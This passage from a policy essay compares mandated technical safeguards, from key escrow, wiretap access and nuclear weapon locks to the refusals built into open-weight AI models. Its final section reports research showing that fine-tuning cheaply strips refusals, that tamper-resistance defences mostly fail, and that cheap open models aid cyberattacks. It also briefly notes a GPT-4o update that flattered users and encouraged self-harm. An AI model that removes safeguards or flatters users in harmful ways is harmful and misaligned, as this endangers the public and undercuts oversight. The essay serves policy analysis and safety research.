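A legal duty to use key escrow could have solved the problem of voluntary adoption, at least among companies with offices and customers in the United States. It would not have removed free programs such as PGP from the internet, and how much that matters depends on whether criminals would have switched to them. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) mentions a 2018 essay in which technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew that police could get into one. NIST had assumed in 1994 that they would.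 Both are probably right about some criminals, since a careful drug dealer would switch while a careless one would keep using whatever is on the phone. A compulsory Clipper might therefore have been quite useful to the police but done little against foreign spies.

Unlike the other problems, the risk of storing the keys grows under a mandate. When few people used Clipper, few thieves had a reason to attack the floppy disks that held the keys. A compulsory system would have put the keys to a whole country's conversations in two places, where staff would have had to answer requests from many police forces within hours. Splitting each key between two agencies protects against one dishonest employee, but it helps less against a forged request that both agencies believe.

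In July 2015, when the FBI was again asking for access, fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze, Diffie and Landau, extended this argument in *Keys Under Doormats*. They thought escrow had become harder since the 1990s. Messaging programs had begun to make a new key for each session and delete it afterwards, so that someone who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. An access requirement would force someone to keep those keys. It would also make systems more complicated, which tends to create new flaws, and it would concentrate valuable keys where an attacker could steal them all at once. A company with customers in a hundred countries would also have to decide which governments to give access to.

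The paper is persuasive about the direction of these risks but less so about their size. It does not show that every possible access scheme would be worse than none, because that also depends on how much encryption harms investigations. The evidence on that harm has changed a great deal.

### How often encryption blocks a wiretap

When Blaze looked back in 2011, little of the harm that police had predicted had appeared. In the American courts' latest annual wiretap report at the time, investigators had met encryption in 6 of 3,194 cases, and it had not kept them from getting the evidence in any of the six. Blaze's explanation was that a message has to be readable somewhere, usually on a computer or phone at one end, and that investigators with a particular suspect had learned to look there. Encryption therefore mostly prevented mass interception.

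The count stayed low for some years. The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016) found that police met encryption they could not break in 11 of the 4,148 wiretaps in 2015. The FBI had already objected to this use of the numbers. The Intercept's *FBI keeps telling purely theoretical encryption horror stories* (2015) reported that Hess, an FBI official, said at an event that agents who expected a suspect to use encryption did not bother to seek a wiretap, so the case never entered the count. This is plausible, since some companies likewise never applied for export licences because they expected a refusal. But officials at the same event could not say how often encryption had defeated an investigation.

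The figures for 2025 differ sharply from the ones that reassured Blaze. According to U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, investigators encountered encryption in 229 state wiretaps and 296 federal ones, and could not read the messages in 486 of these 525 cases.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Could not decipher it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 |
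| 2024 | about 2,300 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

Encryption prevented investigators from decoding messages in about 28 per cent of the wiretaps that judges authorised in 2025, compared with roughly a quarter of one per cent ten years earlier. The number of such cases fell between 2024 and 2025, but the number of wiretaps fell faster, so the share rose. The total for 2024 is an estimate based on the percentage fall that the courts reported. The true share for 2025 may be higher, because prosecutors had sent no report on 329 of the 1,735 authorised wiretaps.

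The effect on investigations is harder to determine. A wiretap with some unreadable messages may still produce ordinary phone calls that convict someone, and police may get the same messages from a seized phone or a cooperative witness. The courts do not count how often either happens. The fall in wiretaps since 2015 also does not prove that Hess was right. The Drug Enforcement Administration alone went from 1,157 wiretaps in 2024 to 416 in 2025, after clearing a backlog of old cases.

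Still, the wiretap reports no longer support the argument that the police were imagining the problem, which appeared about twenty years after they warned of it. Their complaint has also moved from wiretaps to encryption in general. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025) describes American officials objecting to "warrant-proof" encryption, meaning systems that only the users can unlock, even if a judge orders access. The British government made the same case in November 2026, comparing a suspect's online data with a house, a car or a parcel that a judge can authorise the police to search.

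### Britain's order to Apple

Britain has tried to get access without an official store of keys by ordering Apple to remain able to open its customers' data. The order concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud backups. Unless a customer turns it on, Apple holds the keys and can hand over the customer's files when a court requires it. Turning it on keeps the keys on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot open the files for a court.

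The British government served Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain its ability to help investigators. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection in Britain, apparently to comply. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to something one hears about in China. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, reports that Britain later limited its demand to UK users and that Apple went back to court to fight that version too.

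For almost two years ministers would not say whether a notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that it did and ruled that the government had not shown any danger in admitting it. The notice's lawfulness is still undecided, and the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) notes that people outside Britain could still turn the setting on two days after the ruling.

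The government stresses that it has no direct access to Apple's systems and that the notice only requires the company to keep doing what it has done for years. This approach avoids some of Clipper's problems, because ministers did not have to design a chip or persuade anyone to buy it, and they could put pressure on one large company with a British business to protect. But British customers in general lost a protection against thieves and hackers as well as against the police, while a criminal can still keep backups on a hard drive or use software that Apple does not control.

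The narrowed demand's main exemption is reportedly for everyone outside the UK. The notice is secret, so the public cannot tell whether it treats the accounts of ministers, soldiers or intelligence officers differently. Clipper's limits were more public. It was a standard for sensitive but unclassified communications, so the government kept classified information on other equipment, although federal agencies were supposed to use escrowed products for much of their routine business.

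### The EU's plan to scan messages

In 2022 the European Commission proposed that authorities could order messaging services to look for child sexual abuse material, including in encrypted chats. A service that cannot read its users' messages can do this only through client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a picture before encrypting it. The encryption stays strong and the police hold no key, but the software still examines the message on an outsider's behalf, and it could later be used to search for other kinds of pictures.

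The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which member states discussed that October, kept detection orders as a last resort for services with a high risk of abuse. Scanning in encrypted services would cover pictures, videos and links, and users would have to consent. The draft exempted accounts that the state used for national security, law and order or military purposes from detection. This exemption would cover a police officer's work account but not a lawyer's or a doctor's.

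Governments could not agree on compulsory scanning. In a later note, the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed deleting the articles on detection orders and making permanent the temporary rules that let companies scan voluntarily. The exemption for state accounts was part of the plan for those orders, so it would matter again if they returned. The Commission, Parliament and Council texts, which the Council set out side by side in December 2025, all cover messaging services that are available to the public. An army's internal network is therefore outside their scope even without an exemption.

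Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo already scan messages voluntarily. The temporary EU rules that allow this, renewed in July 2026, run until 3 April 2028 and expressly exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. In practice, this exempts people who choose an encrypted app, including any offenders.

The talks on permanent rules were still open in early December 2026. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content from the rules. At least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known abuse pictures, new ones and grooming, meaning adults who approach children to abuse them. The Parliament wanted to limit searches to known pictures and particular suspects, with approval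 in advance.

Then a leaked document upset the provisional agreement on encryption. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports the German bar association's warning that Ireland, then chairing the Council, had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted chats. The association thinks this could allow companies to voluntarily scan chats on users' phones. Nearly 600 scientists had just signed an open letter against the plan, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a post by a longstanding campaigner against the plan. Negotiators had scheduled the planned final round for 8 December, but Reuter thought it far from certain that they would finish.

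## Have any built-in technical requirements held, and why?

Some built-in technical requirements have lasted for decades, unlike the Clipper chip. American phone companies still have to be able to tap a customer's line, and many copiers and image programs still refuse to reproduce banknotes. The usual explanation, which is roughly right, is that such requirements fall on a few manufacturers, burden ordinary users very little and give people little reason to evade them. But it does not explain why the American government stopped degrading civilian GPS even though it owned every satellite, or how it got its armed forces to accept unwanted locks on nuclear weapons.

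### Wiretap access in the phone network

The U.S. *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994) requires phone companies to keep their networks tappable. When police have a court order or other lawful authority, a carrier must be able to isolate one customer's calls, identify who called whom, and deliver the calls and those records to police at a location away from its premises, without disturbing the customer's service.

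Congress left the engineering to the industry. The police cannot demand a particular design or veto a new service. A carrier complies if it meets a published industry standard. *Assistance capability requirements* (2020), from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the phone companies, gives J-STD-025 as an example. The FCC can write its own standard if someone complains that the industry's is missing or inadequate.

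The law's terms were also fairly generous to companies. Equipment makers had to supply the necessary features but could charge a reasonable price for them. A carrier that told the government it couldn't run as many wiretaps at once as officials wanted counted as compliant on that point until the government agreed to pay for the upgrade. A court can enforce the law only if the police have no reasonable alternative and the carrier could realistically have complied.

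Compliance is easier to check than it was with Clipper because the police regularly use the wiretap feature. If a carrier cannot deliver a suspect's calls, the investigator with the court order finds out.

The duty covers much less than all communications, though. Congress left out information services, which include electronic messaging, and private networks, such as a company's internal phone system. A carrier also does not have to decrypt what a customer has encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. The FCC can extend the duty to services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service, and it later did so for broadband and some internet calling. But the law still does not cover encrypted messaging apps. Even when phone companies comply fully, investigators can therefore fail to read messages, as they did in more than a quarter of wiretaps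 in 2025, according to the courts' figures. Most people who moved to these apps probably did so because they liked them, not to hide from the police.

A network built for tapping is also attractive to spies. In September 2024, news reports revealed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government, had broken into American phone companies. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) reports that the group breached at least eight of these companies, in a campaign that affected dozens of countries. The hackers got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, not through a secret opening in the wiretap equipment.

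It is less clear what the hackers did with that equipment once inside. American officials have said that they could record phone calls at will. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said that the hackers had copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. This means they reached material connected with official surveillance, but the statement does not establish that they started their own wiretaps using the systems CALEA requires.

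To prevent misuse, CALEA requires carriers to ensure that nobody can start an interception on their premises without lawful authority and the active involvement of one of their employees. In January 2025 the FCC interpreted the law more broadly, as a duty to secure the whole network. In November, under new leadership, it withdrew that interpretation over one commissioner's dissent. The majority argued that a law about wiretaps in one part of a network could not govern how companies manage the rest. It preferred the carriers' voluntary commitments to patch equipment faster and search for intruders. CALEA therefore places a firm duty on carriers to build in wiretap access, but their duty to protect that access is much narrower.

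### Banknotes that copiers recognise

Colour copiers and scanners made counterfeiting possible for people with no printing skills. According to Currency News, a trade publication, the central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, set up a study group on the problem in the early 1990s. In May 2000 their governors authorised work on a system to deter people from using personal computers to counterfeit money. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which developed the system, now has 36 central banks and note printers as members, according to its page *About CBCDG*.

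The system relies on a digital watermark, from a company called Digimarc, that designers embed in the note's artwork. When a user tries to copy a protected note, the equipment or software detects it, stops the process and alerts the user. Anyone with a banknote and a scanner can easily check compliance.

The central banks have an advantage that few regulators share, because they print the notes that the machines must recognise. They can mark every new note, so the detector can work without having to infer the user's intent. Dangerous requests to a chatbot have no such mark for a safeguard to detect.

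This is also the only one of these requirements that was never mandatory. The group works through agreements with several leading hardware and software makers, and describes their adoption as voluntary. These companies had little to lose by adopting it, since hardly any honest customers buy a printer to copy money. They also had a reason to adopt it, because a maker whose product became popular with forgers would get bad publicity.

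The central banks seem satisfied with the system, because they renewed the agreement behind it two years early, extending it to the end of 2029. The renewal is weak evidence of how many forgeries the system prevents. A serious forger can look for an old scanner or a program without the detector, but the system is still useful because it probably stops casual forgers, such as a teenager with a colour printer.

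### Satellite navigation for civilians

The US government once used the satellites of GPS, its navigation system, to limit the accuracy available to the public, so manufacturers did not have to build the limit into their receivers. A receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second, so even a tiny timing error matters to a ship entering a harbour. Under the policy, called Selective Availability, the satellites gave the public slightly wrong information, and military receivers used secret keys to remove the errors.

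The government owned all the GPS satellites, so nobody could refuse to comply, but users could work around the errors. A ground station that knows its exact location can compare it with the position GPS gives and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The current munitions list does not cover satellites that only broadcast such corrections, according to *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*, a Commerce Department presentation (Kim, 2022).

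Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced that the degradation would end at midnight on 1 May, making civilian positions up to ten times more accurate. The government's page on *Selective Availability* says the aim was to make GPS more responsive to civil and commercial users worldwide. Civilian users still worried that the government might turn the errors back on. In September 2007, the government decided to buy the next generation of satellites without Selective Availability, to make the change permanent.

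The government also limited the receivers themselves, and this restriction has lasted. An older version of the munitions list, which the software company Deltek reproduces in *US Munitions List Category XV*, covered receivers designed to give a position above 60,000 feet and at 1,000 knots or more. Airliners fly at about half that speed and two-thirds of that height, but a ballistic missile can exceed both limits. Manufacturers could sell receivers abroad as ordinary goods if they programmed them to stop working beyond the limits.

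The current threshold comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. Kim explains that the stricter missile-related controls apply to airborne receivers that work at speeds above 600 metres per second, about 1,170 knots. Most commercial receivers fall into a much less restrictive category. Receivers specially designed for military use are on the munitions list whatever their speed. The American armed forces can use receivers without the speed limit, but a company needs permission to export them.

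Like the 40-bit limit on encryption, the limit of 600 metres per second on satellite navigation receivers is a number that officials can test, by feeding a receiver simulated signals. Drivers and hikers will never notice this limit, whereas the 40-bit limit left ordinary customers with poor security. Customers would notice some of the limits proposed for AI chips much sooner than the speed limit.

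The receiver limit offers little protection against a government that can build its own receiver, because the civilian signal is public and the cut-off can be a few lines of software. The limit has lasted a long time, which shows that manufacturers can easily tolerate it. It is much harder to tell whether it has seriously hindered any missile programme.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Military users were exempt from both GPS limits, but the American government did impose a safeguard on its own armed forces' nuclear weapons. By 1960 it had placed these weapons across Western Europe, including on allied air forces' planes. When a congressional delegation visited that December, the only sign of American control over a nuclear-armed plane at one German airfield was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

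Stevens (2001), who worked as an engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, writes in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that Sandia had developed a coded switch to help prevent accidental detonations. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos scientist who advised the delegation, realised that the same switch could control who was able to use a weapon. This led to the permissive action link (PAL), which interrupts the weapon's arming circuit until someone enters the right code.

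Early codes had four digits, so a thief who could try one every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours. Later models accepted longer codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons that the United States had placed with NATO commands, for American and allied forces alike. His order appears in The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), together with advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do:

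- stop a single deranged person
- meet the legal and political requirements for American control
- prevent troops from using a weapon without permission during a crisis or a battle
- make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it

He thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. It could not guarantee that a captured weapon would be useless, because that required a mechanism to destroy the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock. He also had no suitable lock for the Davy Crockett, a very small missile that troops might carry close to the front.

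Money was not much of an obstacle. Wiesner estimated that it would cost about $3 million to put locks on the most urgent group of weapons, which were the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the widest option, and the Atomic Energy Commission received about $23 million for it.

The armed services were harder to satisfy. According to Stevens, some official studies in 1961 did not recommend the locks, because their members believed guarding the weapons was enough. The laboratory had called the device a "prescribed" action link, but the services insisted on "permissive", a change that reflected an argument between civilian and military officials over control of the weapons. When the batteries for the early locks proved unreliable, two Sandia engineers helping in Europe also had to calm what Stevens calls extreme resentment among the military.

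Others asked whether equipment installed in such a hurry would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner replied that the locks were simple and that, if necessary, headquarters could give the code to the American custodian in the field, leaving the weapon as ready to use as before. This offered commanders practical reassurance, but it also meant that a lock could protect very little, depending on who had the code.

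Kennedy had more power over these users than any regulator has over the public, because he was their commander and government laboratories designed the weapons. The services also came to value the locks, which let them spread weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them. Even so, in 1974 the defence secretary learned that many short-range nuclear weapons still had no PAL, and fitting the rest took about two more years.

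Kennedy's order did not cover the long-range Minuteman missiles based in the United States. The United States Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on them until officials had considered a feasibility report. Minuteman launch centres did have a panel that unlocked the missiles with an eight-digit code. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, maintains that until 1977 the code was 00000000 and that all the crews knew it.

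The Air Force told Congress that crews had never used eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair's documents make that hard to believe. A 1973 manual instructed crews to keep the switches at 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. The official history of the Strategic Air Command for 1977 describes a plan for "removing the launch enable code" from the launch centres, so that crews would have to receive it with a launch order. Before then, an inspector who checked only for a lock would have found one in every launch centre and missed that the code was there too.

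The command finally made the change to save money. It wanted fewer crews, which meant letting one of the two officers on duty sleep, so it needed something to replace the second person on watch.

### Comparing the requirements

The requirements met the four conditions for enforcement to different degrees:

| Requirement | Specification | Check | Enforcement point | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
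| Wiretap access | Industry standard | Police use it | Phone companies | Court order | Still in force, but many messages now fall outside it |
| Banknote detection | Mark in the note | Try to copy a note | Makers of copiers and software | None | Still in use |
| GPS degradation | Set by the government | Measure the error | The satellites | None needed | Ended in 2000 |
| GPS receiver limits | A speed | Simulated signals | Exporting manufacturers | Export law | Still in force |
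| Nuclear locks | A code | Mostly internal | Weapons laboratories and commanders | Military discipline | Installed slowly |

These five requirements cannot prove a general rule, since there are so few of them and most are well known because they lasted. They do help test the usual explanation.

Having few manufacturers makes enforcement possible because the government knows whom to instruct, but it does not make a requirement last. The Clipper chip had one main manufacturer and failed in the market, and the single operator of GPS reversed its own policy.

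The burden on users explains more. Hardly anyone had a reason to campaign against a speed limit for receivers or against banknote detection, which manufacturers adopted without any threat of punishment. Selective Availability made GPS worse for every civilian, and the government eventually put civilians' interests first. The nuclear locks fit this explanation badly, because their users thought the burden was heavy and had to accept them anyway. Those users had a commander who could overrule them, while companies and foreign governments have no such commander. Even his authority did not guarantee that every weapon had a lock twelve years later.

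The weakest part of the explanation is the claim that requirements hold only if evading them brings little benefit. A forger who evades the banknote detector can make money, and a missile designer who evades the receiver limit gets better guidance. These requirements survive because almost everyone else has no reason to evade them. Wiretap access has declined for a different reason. People left the phone network for services they preferred, and most of them weren't thinking about the police.

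## Can a safeguard survive in a model that anyone can download?

Trained refusals do not last in an open-weight model if someone with the weights wants to remove them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has held up better in tests, at least for biology, but the evidence comes from small models. A fraudster may gain a lot from a model that never refuses, whereas hardly any driver would gain from removing the speed limit in a satellite navigation receiver. One skilled person can remove a model's refusals and share the altered model with everyone else.

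The provider of a hosted model can correct a mistake after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this rollback with the case of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published. People download it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI could stop offering it, but the existing copies would keep working.

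Open-weight models also tend to be passed among several people, often in different countries, and each person may alter the model before passing it on. This makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a harmful version. The developer's filters and account monitoring stay on its own machines, so a legal duty to filter or monitor the copies can bind only the people who run them.

### How long refusals last

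*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well refusals withstand alteration in 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. All were fairly small, with up to about 8 billion parameters, and five were versions that other researchers had hardened. The team altered each model in nine ways, some hostile and some imitating a customer's ordinary changes, and tried 40 settings for each.

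They counted a result only if the altered model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition the results could mislead, because a badly damaged model may agree to any request but be unable to give useful help. When the team ignored the condition, one model's test score fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

The team then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were specific and convincing. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after its most damaging alteration. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, reached 0.88 and 0.93 in a more limited trial. A convincing answer can be wrong, so these scores are better evidence about whether models refuse than about how much a criminal would learn.

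Even harmless retraining weakened the refusals, so some customers will lose the safeguard by accident. Some models had weak refusals to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.64 before anyone altered it.

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three models and found that none reliably withstood tampering. One method, TAR, lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A hardened model published by TAR's inventors did somewhat better, but it scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. A few defences helped against a much weaker attack, so they might stop someone who gives up easily. One of them reduced a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07.

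Inventors of these defences usually report better results than independent testers get. The usual measure is the number of training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, that a defence can withstand. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often claim thousands or tens of thousands, but the best result other teams have confirmed for this kind of defence is several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although an attacker might have more trouble finding suitable training data.

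Few developers report working on the problem. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten leading open-weight model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations. Six developers at least briefly mentioned leaving unsafe material out of the training data, and none mentioned training the model to resist alteration. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model would do if a hostile user retrained it. Developers may do more than they write down, but this documentation would give a regulator little to check.

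### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A refusal conceals knowledge that the model still has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from acquiring the knowledge. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training set. For the last phase of training, a milder version used a second program to read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. This two-stage filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

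The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also substantially resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology, through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Models with defences added after training withstood less than a tenth as much of this training.

This is the most encouraging result for safeguards meant to survive publication, but the protection has a large gap. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user gave it, such as a scientific paper. None of the defences the team tried worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

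The models were also far weaker than the ones governments worry about. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half the questions correctly on a four-choice biology test, where guessing would get a quarter right. The questions covered harmless knowledge that tends to go with dangerous knowledge, so the experiment did not directly measure whether a model could help make a weapon. Casper and colleagues leave open whether a larger model could work out some of the missing material from what remains. They also report that one attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective.

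Filtering seems to work best when developers can leave out a whole area of science. It has done little to change simpler tendencies, such as using abusive language or agreeing to harmful requests. It may also be a poor fit for hacking, because defending computers takes much of the same knowledge as attacking them. A law might therefore reasonably require filtering for some biology but not for cybersecurity.

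Inspectors would also need to see the training data, since they can't easily tell from a finished model what its developer left out. A developer could in principle use cryptographic proofs to show that it excluded certain data without revealing the rest, but producing such a proof for a large model currently takes far too much computing.

### How capable and how popular open models are

The best downloadable models are only months behind the best hosted ones, too short a gap for a mandate on hosted models to cover most of the danger. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares models' ability to attack computer systems. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best hosted models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack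 on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a hosted model released almost seven months earlier. In the institute's tests of downloadable models from 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Refusals hardly slowed the testers. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with the older Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, from DeepSeek, another Chinese company.

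The simulated networks had no defenders, and the seven-month figure is based on fewer tests than the four-month one. The gap also depends on the task. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in late January 2026. On structured cybersecurity tasks, the model was competitive with hosted models about two months older, but it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

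In April 2026 two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If downloadable models trailed hosted ones by four to seven months, equally capable versions would have been available between August and November, but AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether downloadable models would make the same jump.

Estimates of how many people use open-weight models are much less reliable. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models have roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of competing models. That figure comes from a single week in February 2026. According to *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026),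 the ten most popular models processed 8.7 trillion tokens that week, and the Chinese models among them accounted for 5.3 trillion, or 61 per cent.

The whole platform was processing about 12.1 trillion tokens a week. Chinese models in the top ten therefore accounted for about 44 per cent of all traffic, and the full Chinese share could have been anywhere from 44 to 72 per cent, depending on who made the models outside the top ten. The week was also unusual because one Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, processed 2.45 trillion tokens, almost three times as many as the week before, partly because two programming tools had offered it free. If its traffic had stayed at the previous week's level, the Chinese share of the top ten would have been about 52 per cent.

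The lead lasted. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the top five models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight. But OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, companies that buy access straight from a developer, and copies that people run on their own machines. A mandate has the most trouble reaching those local copies.

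Counting tokens gives extra weight to cheap models that programmers leave running on long tasks. Programming made up more than half of OpenRouter's traffic by the end of 2025, and one leading American model cost ten to twenty times as much as its Chinese competitors. The 61 per cent is therefore good evidence that many programmers like Chinese open-weight models, but it does not reliably measure how many people use them or how much AI use escapes regulation.

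Some of that use is criminal. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attackers who use AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to widely available hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

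The NCSC gave no figures for how many attackers used each source, so its warning does not show that removing open models would have prevented the rise. It also said that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, their activity was easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. According to the agency's evidence, cheap models have made familiar attacks faster and more common. This is a smaller danger than the one many people have in mind when they call for restricting these models.

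### The argument over restricting release

Opponents of restricting downloadable models argue that restrictions would push people towards models with less oversight. Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes this case in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, a downloaded model may be the only way to use capable AI without sending data abroad. Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels and foreign suppliers if governments restrict such models without offering a supervised alternative.

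His evidence for this movement is mostly indirect. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent said their organisations suspected or knew that employees were using banned public AI tools. Smugglers have moved at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips. These are cases of people evading rules on AI, but they don't show what happens when a government restricts the publication of weights.

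Graylin and Rosenwasser offer a more direct case in two releases that they see as responses to the American order against Anthropic in June 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as available without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Chinese weights. Z.ai may well have timed its announcement to follow the order, but it can't have trained the model overnight. Chinese models had also taken their large share of OpenRouter's traffic by February, months before the order, probably mostly because of their low prices.

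The argument is more convincing when it predicts the effect of a rule in only one country. The most popular open-weight models on OpenRouter are Chinese, so users would still have strong alternatives if the United States stopped American companies from publishing weights. European banks had a similar option in the 1990s, when they could buy German encryption. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* adds that a developer cannot check every customer's identity and still offer a model openly. Export controls would also not address misuse within the United States.

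Gomes points out that researchers have also weakened the refusals of hosted models whose providers let customers retrain them. But the provider can inspect the customer's training data, close the account and withdraw the altered model, and nobody can do these things with a downloaded copy.

That difference is the main argument for restriction. Few dispute that publication is irreversible, but how much that matters depends on what the model adds to what is already available. Just Security argues that another open model may add little risk if similar ones exist, but a great deal if it can do something new, such as help to design a biological weapon. Casper and colleagues, who take the dangers seriously, say it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models create than closed ones.

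The danger of a downloadable model also depends on whether defenders can catch up. Software companies can fix the flaws that today's models find, so a copy downloaded in 2026 will probably be a less useful hacking tool in a few years. Protecting a population against a new disease takes much longer, so permanent access to a model that could help create one would be worse.

AISI treats the gap between hosted and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best hosted models to find weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards. Keeping the most capable model's weights private extends that time, but withholding a model that only matches several already available to download adds almost none. The measurements therefore support restricting a model that is clearly ahead in a dangerous capability more than restricting open weights in general.

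Just Security proposes roughly this kind of selection. Developers would assess each model before release, under independent oversight. They could publish the less risky ones freely but would offer the most dangerous only to vetted researchers. Casper and colleagues also favour releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch how a limited group uses a model before publishing it. The results on refusals suggest that any such assessment should test what the model can do after someone has altered it, because others can remove the original's safeguards.

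### Duties for hosting sites

Governments could also regulate the websites that distribute models and the companies that run them. Gomes suggests making platforms liable for models they run without hardware-backed proof of what is running. He also points to the EU's revised product liability law, which could make companies that deploy altered models pay for the harm those models cause.

The EU's AI Act uses a measure of risk, the amount of computing, that officials can check easily but that is a poor guide to how dangerous an alteration is. It presumes that a model needs the strictest treatment if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Someone who alters a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude minor adjustments. Gomes points out that removing a model's refusals takes very little computing,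 so the most dangerous alterations can fall below the threshold.

Large hosting sites are an obvious place to enforce safeguards, but they would have many models to check. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, and according to Casper and colleagues it can struggle to find and remove the ones that break its rules. People have made thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. Working out which models descend from which would take millions of comparisons with current methods, and ordinary changes to a model often remove the hidden marks that developers use to identify it.

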